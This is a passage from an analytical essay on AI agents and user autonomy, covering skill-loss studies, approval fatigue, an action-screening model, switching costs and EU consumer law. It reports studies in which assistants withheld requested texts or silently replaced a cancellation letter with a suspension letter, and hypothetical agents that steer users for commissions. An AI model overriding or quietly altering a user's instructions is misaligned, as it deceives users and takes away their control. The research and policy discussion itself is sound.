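*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, drew much more public attention. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who had proposed software agents in 1994. The team had 54 people write short essays in three sessions over several months while a cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no help. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions, so some who had used ChatGPT now wrote without help.

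The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered the least of what they had written. In the first session, 15 of the 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. Some differences remained when ChatGPT users wrote without the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

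Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on that study, argue that it supports much less. By their calculation, it needed about 159 participants. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings and did not explain clearly how they had allowed for chance findings. Fewer significant connections need not mean less thinking, and in some frequency bands the ChatGPT group had stronger connections than the search group. People who felt that an essay was not theirs may have been right, since a chatbot had written much of it. Being unable to quote a sentence also doesn't show that someone failed to understand the argument. The study shows that people remember little of what they didn't write, but it is poor evidence that ChatGPT damaged their ability to write.

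Larger experiments have tested performance directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a series of fraction problems. Some could use a chatbot that had been given each answer. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

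That gap was partly an artefact. The researchers had removed anyone who could not solve a few early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could use it to pass. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, instead began with a test that participants took without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without a chatbot, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so it may not have caused these differences, although all the groups had done about equally well at the start.

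Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to lose an ability. The people without AI had also just practised on a dozen problems. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people miss practice when a chatbot does the work, and that some get used to quick answers and give up sooner. An agent could have the same effect on Ruth every day, but nobody can tell from a 15-minute session how large that effect would be after a year.

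School studies cover longer periods. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 secondary school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. As *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises, these students' practice scores rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without GPT-4. A version designed to guide students without giving them the answer largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

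*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Its main result, according to *PAUSE* (2026), was that students began to spend much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and later did worse on that kind of material in supervised tests. The data covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years. The study did not assign students at random, but its scale and length make a temporary effect less likely.

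Ruth already knows how to plan a week, while students are still acquiring abilities, so evidence that AI gets in the way of learning doesn't show that it removes skills an adult already has. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. Adults solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but the people who asked may already have been finding the puzzles harder. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reviews the main experiments and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill. It also mentions an experiment in which people did better with AI and no worse afterwards.

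### Can users still check their agents?

Defenders can argue that even if people lose some skills, they keep the one they need, which is supervising the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this skill is at risk too. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about pilots and plant operators. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the task is hardest.

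In their account, the user of an agent wants a result but is also supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. The agent produces plans and actions faster than she can examine them, so she begins to approve requests without reading them. She also stops doing the task herself, and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot errors. If the operator then treats her approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would lead to more careless approvals.

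Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since users rarely read explanations closely and can trust wrong ones. Their suggested remedies include having people regularly do the task without AI, having them write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and occasionally planting errors to test whether they are still paying attention.

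The paper takes a position and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is weak, including the essay study, and much of the rest comes from programmers and other professionals. It also combines fatigue with loss of skill, although a tired supervisor needs sleep and one who has forgotten how to do the task needs practice. Ruth's situation is easier than a programmer's in one respect, because she doesn't need expert knowledge to see that a meeting is on the wrong day. She might need it to judge an insurance policy, and if she hasn't read one in five years, her "looks good" could mean very little.

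### Which abilities matter for autonomy

People who use satellite navigation seem to get worse at finding their own way. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers for a study published in 2020, and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used navigation most had declined most, though the sample is very small and the result is only a correlation. Even if this happened to Ruth, she would still decide where to go. If her phone died, she would be lost for an hour, and she would know it. She would be less able to act without her phone, but her aims would be as much her own as before.

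Losing practice in weighing her priorities would be different. One evening Ruth might have to choose between a run, a friend who sounds unhappy and an early night. Such choices teach her how much each matters to her, partly because she sometimes gets them wrong. If her agent fills the evening for her, she saves a minute of thought but learns nothing about herself. She would also need the ability to weigh her priorities to notice when her agent's plans no longer suit her. She would know if she could no longer read a map, but if she lost touch with what she wants, she might find every suggestion acceptable.

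*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on training doctors, explains how a sensible person could lose a skill by delegating. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they erode the skill. No single evening is worth much thought, so Ruth never has a good reason to stop delegating.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues, however, that people who hand over technical work may have more capacity for judgement and could become better at it. If an agent handled her contracts and rotas, Ruth might think harder about whether she wants to change jobs. She would also still weigh priorities at work and with her family, where no agent decides for her. The paper acknowledges that there is no sure way to prevent people from always delegating the same narrow skill. Much may depend on which tasks they hand over, because an agent that decides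 whether a user should visit her mother this month affects her priorities in a way that one finding the cheapest train does not.

The skill studies don't show which of these possibilities is right. They tested people on spotting polyps, solving fractions, writing essays and doing puzzles, and most of these tasks have right answers that a researcher can count. *PAUSE* describes the closest evidence, a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially the young. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first, and thinking critically is different from knowing what one cares about. Some people also give up sooner after using AI, which may be relevant because hard personal decisions take persistence, but solving fractions is very different from making such decisions. Some Claude users sent messages the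 chatbot had scripted and then said "it wasn't me", but their conversations don't show whether they had become worse at finding their own words.

Measuring a loss in the ability to decide would be difficult even with willing participants, because there is no correct answer to a choice such as whether to see a friend or go for a run. Researchers could look for indirect signs. People who are out of practice at deciding might follow presets more often in decisions that matter to them, choose less consistently from week to week, or find it harder to explain their choices. But each sign also has a harmless explanation, such as a change of mind.

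Hospital records let the Polish doctors learn that they were finding fewer adenomas, but Ruth has no record of how well her evenings matched what she cared about. Any friends she still sees may have a better idea than she does.

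## Can permissions, design and law keep users in charge?

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes held two public debates on whether people should operate their software themselves or delegate to agents. Shneiderman, who headed the University of Maryland's human-computer interaction laboratory, thought the central issue was responsibility. He argued that people would take responsibility for what they did with a computer only if they understood the display, could predict what the software would do and felt in control of it. Maes replied that people had too much to keep track of to do everything themselves.

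Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software whose actions are fast, visible and easy to reverse. In the published debate, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he gave the example of a chart that showed 4,700 young offenders as dots. Some dots formed unexpected lines, which turned out to represent people brought in on the same day after drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

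Maes answered that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the job to a mechanic. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. Maes agreed that this meant giving up control over details, but she thought users had to understand what an agent was doing and never feel out of control.

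This brought the two closer together. Shneiderman particularly liked Maes's principle that an agent should show users its model of them, and complained that most agents didn't. He later told a story about his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague had used it to photograph the debate, and almost every picture was blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but thought the photographer and the manufacturer might share responsibility.

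### What users can control

Defenders of today's agents argue, much as Maes did, that the user chooses which accounts to connect, approves important actions, corrects the agent's mistakes and can switch it off. If all of this works, an operator has little room to steer her, because she can refuse a bad proposal, delete a mistaken note or leave.

OpenAI told users "You're always in control" when it launched an earlier agent in July 2025. The agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence", and users could interrupt it at any time. News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, an archived news story, quotes Burns, an independent analyst, who called such a promise "easy to say".

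The controls have since become more detailed. Ortiz reports that a Dot's owner, in addition to setting what it may do alone and approving its purchases, can now monitor, stop or redirect its background work in a new activity view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, users of OpenAI's workplace agents can require approval for actions such as sending an email or creating a calendar entry. With that setting, Ruth's agent would have needed her approval before moving Thursday's meeting.

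Users can also control what some agents remember. Since 2024, ChatGPT has let people read and delete the memories it saves about them, or turn memory off. OpenClaw keeps its notes in text files on the user's computer, where the user can edit them. Ruth could have used either control to find the note about spending less, but only if she had suspected that a note was the reason she wasn't seeing her friends' invitations.

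*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which came out of a three-day workshop with 30 experts in March 2026, explains why nominal control may not be enough. To oversee an agent, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for contesting and repairing mistakes. Ruth has a stop button and authority over her own accounts, but she doesn't know what the agent leaves out, and stopping it won't get her friends to invite her again. A complete log would help, but someone else might obtain this detailed record of her private life.

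### Thirty requests a day

Suppose Ruth's agent asks for her approval 30 times a day, or 900 times in a 30-day month. One request in 100 goes against her wishes, which makes nine a month. She reads one request in five with care and approves the rest at a glance, so she catches about two of the nine and approves about seven. If she complains, the operator can truthfully say that she agreed to all seven.

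Asking less often helps only if the agent asks about the right actions. If it asked about six randomly chosen actions a day, Ruth might read every request, but the other 24 actions would go ahead without her, including about seven of the nine mistakes.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives some idea of how well software can pick which actions to ask the user about. Users of the company's programming agent had approved 93% of its requests, so Anthropic built a second model to screen the agent's actions. In tests, the screen stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last row of the table assumes that a screen would do as well on Ruth's errands, and that the agent would ask her about whatever it stopped.

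| When the agent asks | Requests a month | Share Ruth reads with care | Bad actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 900 | One in five | About 7 |
| Before a random fifth of actions | 180 | All | About 7 |
| When a screen objects | About 11 | All | 1 or 2 |

That assumption is optimistic. A program can often detect that deleting a folder goes beyond an instruction to rename a file, but it would need a lot of information about Ruth to infer that she would rather see a friend than save $40.

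The one-in-five figure is invented, but it is close to what researchers have measured for phone permissions. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of people paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. Only 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what permissions meant. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment, and found that people paid less attention to a warning each time they saw it. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

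The design of a request can also affect the answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, though only 40 people took part. An operator that wants more approvals could similarly let users approve with one tap but require three to refuse.

People who approve almost every request may still be checking them. If 99 of every 100 requests are fine, someone who reads them all should approve 99%. People may also find better ways to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it work without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for very experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem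 to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. However, programmers can watch the agent work and test the result, while Ruth usually can't watch hers because she is in a meeting when it acts.

### When an agent holds users to their past

Approval can fail even when the user can see the full text of what she is approving. *When History Overrides Intent*, published in October 2026, examined what happens when a user changes her mind but her assistant keeps to the view they developed together.

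In one test, software playing an executive discussed removing a senior employee called Alex with an AI model for ten rounds. The simulated executive then requested a letter or announcement that contradicted the discussion, such as an offer to take Alex back. Without an earlier discussion, five models wrote all 130 requested texts. After the discussion, six models wrote only 197 of 270, and more than a third of those 197 contained changes the user hadn't requested, often apologies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 of its texts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four.

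In a second scenario, a founder decided after a long discussion that the company should stay private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses carried out the decision. Another 36 contained an email that just paused or delayed the plan to go public, and the remaining 45 withheld the email.

The study then tested how people respond by asking 360 Americans to imagine investing $10,000 in a start-up and using an assistant to write a letter recommending it to others. In the scenario, when the lead investor pulled out $6,000, they decided to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Each participant got one of six scripted versions of the assistant's replies.

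| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Questioned the decision without citing it | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% |
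| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Participants found the assistant that swapped the letter no pushier than the one that obeyed. Of the 45 people who sent the swapped letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel it, so they had approved a letter that didn't do what they wanted.

Many of the 34 may have been undecided anyway, since 43% of the people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. Participants had no money at stake and couldn't edit the letter, although they could ask for changes. The histories were also short and scripted, so the study can't show how often an agent with months of memory would do this. Still, the results show that a user can approve a complete text and not get what she asked for.

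The same could happen to Ruth. If she tells her agent in December to accept a dinner invitation, it might consult its October note and draft a reply suggesting January instead. She could easily approve the draft because it is friendly and comes from an agent she trusts.

### The cost of leaving

A user's last control is to switch the agent off or replace it. Suppose Ruth has corrected her agent 300 times over several years, at two minutes each, and would have to repeat those corrections with a new one. That would take ten hours. If she values her time at $20 an hour, switching costs her $200, and a rival that saved her $15 a month would take more than 13 months to make up for it. The agent's operator can therefore treat her somewhat worse than its competitors would and still keep her as a customer.

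No study has yet measured what people lose by leaving an agent after years of use, but search engines offer a comparison. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with American computer users for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). Making Google users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. A third of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never switched back. People may therefore stay with a product because they haven't tried another or don't think about switching, even when switching takes almost no effort. OpenAI seems likely to benefit from this in workplaces, since it plans to turn Dots on by default for business customers after a free trial that ends on 13 January.

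Portable memory would make it easier to switch agents. EU data protection law lets people obtain the data they gave a company in a computer-readable form and take it elsewhere. Guidance from European regulators in 2017 extended this right to data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not to what it infers. Ruth could take her calendar, but might have no right to the agent's conclusion that she hates early flights. Anthropic offers a way around this, in which a user asks her old chatbot to write out what it remembers and gives the text to Claude. She has to trust that the text is complete, but reading it first can help her avoid passing on mistakes.

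Evidence from telephone service suggests that portability can also help customers who stay with their provider. V. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that prices for toll-free service in the United States fell after businesses gained the right to keep their numbers when they changed companies.

### Designs that help people judge

Some designs make users think before they see a machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested several with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most,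 so an operator that chose designs by user ratings would probably drop the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others.

Pauses also stop people from doing things they want to do. In the investment experiment, merely asking whether participants wanted the assistant's view cut the share who sent the letter from 88% to 61%. *When History Overrides Intent* therefore recommends saving such checks for important decisions. It also suggests that when a draft departs from an instruction in a major way, the assistant should point this out outside the draft and ask for separate approval. For Ruth's dinner, the assistant could write above the draft, "You asked me to accept, but this reply postpones."

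Reasons help when the user can check them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. But in the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations made checking much easier than solving the maze. If Ruth's agent told her that an internet offer costs $90 less over two years than the runner-up, she could quickly verify it, whereas "This internet offer suits you best" gives her nothing to check. If the agent also named the best offer from a company that pays no commission, she could see how much a biased ranking might cost her.

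Users also need to know when not to rely on an agent. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) compare AI with older equipment. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil an MRI scan, and pilots memorise what to do when a warning light comes on. AI systems usually give no such signal, so a wrong answer can look like a right one. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this undermines autonomy, because people can't tell when their decisions have stopped serving their values. They are less concerned about a programmer who loses some skill at writing code but achieves more with AI.

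Simple signals of uncertainty have some effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from an imitation AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. The signal has to be accurate to be useful, and Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Ruth would also soon learn to ignore an agent that expressed doubt about every restaurant.

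An undo period might protect her better than another request for permission. Shneiderman wanted actions to be reversible, and an agent could wait ten minutes before telling a colleague that Friday suits her. That works for emails and orders, but it would not help with an invitation she never sees.

### What the law already forbids

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the ban can cover an AI that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, such as the agent that discovers Ruth agrees to almost anything late at night.

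However, the ban applies only to techniques that cause significant harm, according to the law firm summary William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day Part 1*. An agent that talked a confused pensioner out of their savings could violate it. One that costs Ruth $5 on a hotel probably wouldn't, even if a million users each lost $260 a year, or $260 million in total. The Act mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the losses should be added together, but a court would have to accept that reading.

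Other European rules leave gaps. The Digital Services Act forbids deceptive interfaces only on online platforms. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers misleading and aggressive selling by any trader, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance applies it to dark patterns. But the directive was not designed for software that shops for people. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, acknowledges that the old rules predate the data economy and personalisation.

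In the United States, where Muse first appeared, the Federal Trade Commission has general authority to act against unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that the company had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The case shows that existing laws can reach dark patterns. But investigators could look at Amazon's cancellation pages, and an agent's steering may be harder to examine because the agent may say something different to each user.

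### The Digital Fairness Act

In August 2025 Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, warned that Europe's planned reform of consumer law paid little attention to agents that buy things (MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). The European Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 includes two articles on these agents. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work, and the new rules are partly meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

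The articles apply to software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention, even if the user approves every purchase. On first using such an agent, the user would have to choose one of three settings. The agent could ask her to confirm every contract, ask only about certain contracts, such as those above a set price, or enter contracts without asking. She could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asked for consent, it would have to give basic information such as the price and who the seller is.

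If users must choose how much autonomy the agent has, the operator can't preset full autonomy. But Ruth would choose on her first day, when she knows least about the agent, and might never return to the setting. If she chose to confirm every contract, she could end up approving them without reading them. An agent that asked only about expensive or unusual contracts would make better use of her attention.

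None of these settings would have revealed the better hotel that Ruth's agent passed over for a commission. They cover only contracts, so they wouldn't affect which emails and dinner invitations reach her. Other parts of the proposal could help with steering. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the company's business model. But the proposal's ban on harmful personalised prices protects only minors and vulnerable people, and only when the seller is reasonably certain who they are. It wouldn't stop a hotel that knows how much Ruth would pay from charging her more.

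Many people end up in paid contracts they didn't intend because free trials convert by default. Under the proposal, a trial would convert only if the customer expressly agreed at the end. Busch welcomes this in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) but points out that a company could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the trial. He thinks the proposal fills gaps in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

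Others are less satisfied with the proposal. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it still leaves users with too much of the work. Ströbele Romero (2026) warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* whether the proposal would protect people well when it comes to agents and personalised prices.

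The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread violations, or up to $12 billion for a company with revenue of $200 billion. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after the act enters into force. A timetable that appears alongside Busch and colleagues' work has the whole act in force by 2030 at the latest, so Europeans could use Muse and Dots for years before then.

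### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would rather regulate the relationship between companies and users than the interface. Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies holding sensitive data about people should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea into a duty that would forbid companies to use people's data and trust against their interests. Under such a duty, Ruth's agent would have to ignore the hotels' commissions, or at least disclose them and get her informed consent.

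Courts don't assume that everyone who arranges a deal owes such loyalty. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for buyers and took commissions from the lenders did not owe the buyers a duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interests. One buyer still won because his loan was found to be unfair, partly due to the size of the undisclosed commission. An operator that advertises its agent as working on the user's behalf would find it harder to argue that it was plainly pursuing its own interests, but a law could settle in advance whether operators owe users this duty.

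Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and a business that earns its money by influencing users can't easily be loyal to users as well. Defenders of a duty of loyalty to users could answer that this is a reason to change how the business earns its money. For Muse, the duty might rule out fees that vary from seller to seller, but it would require much less of an agent paid for entirely by its users.

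Loyalty to Ruth's interests would still not be enough to protect her autonomy, because an assistant that replaces her letter with a more cautious one may be serving her interests as it understands them. Human agents also have a legal duty to follow lawful instructions, and a law for software could include the same duty. Ruth's agent could then warn her that dinner will cost $40, but if she still wanted to go, it would have to accept the invitation.
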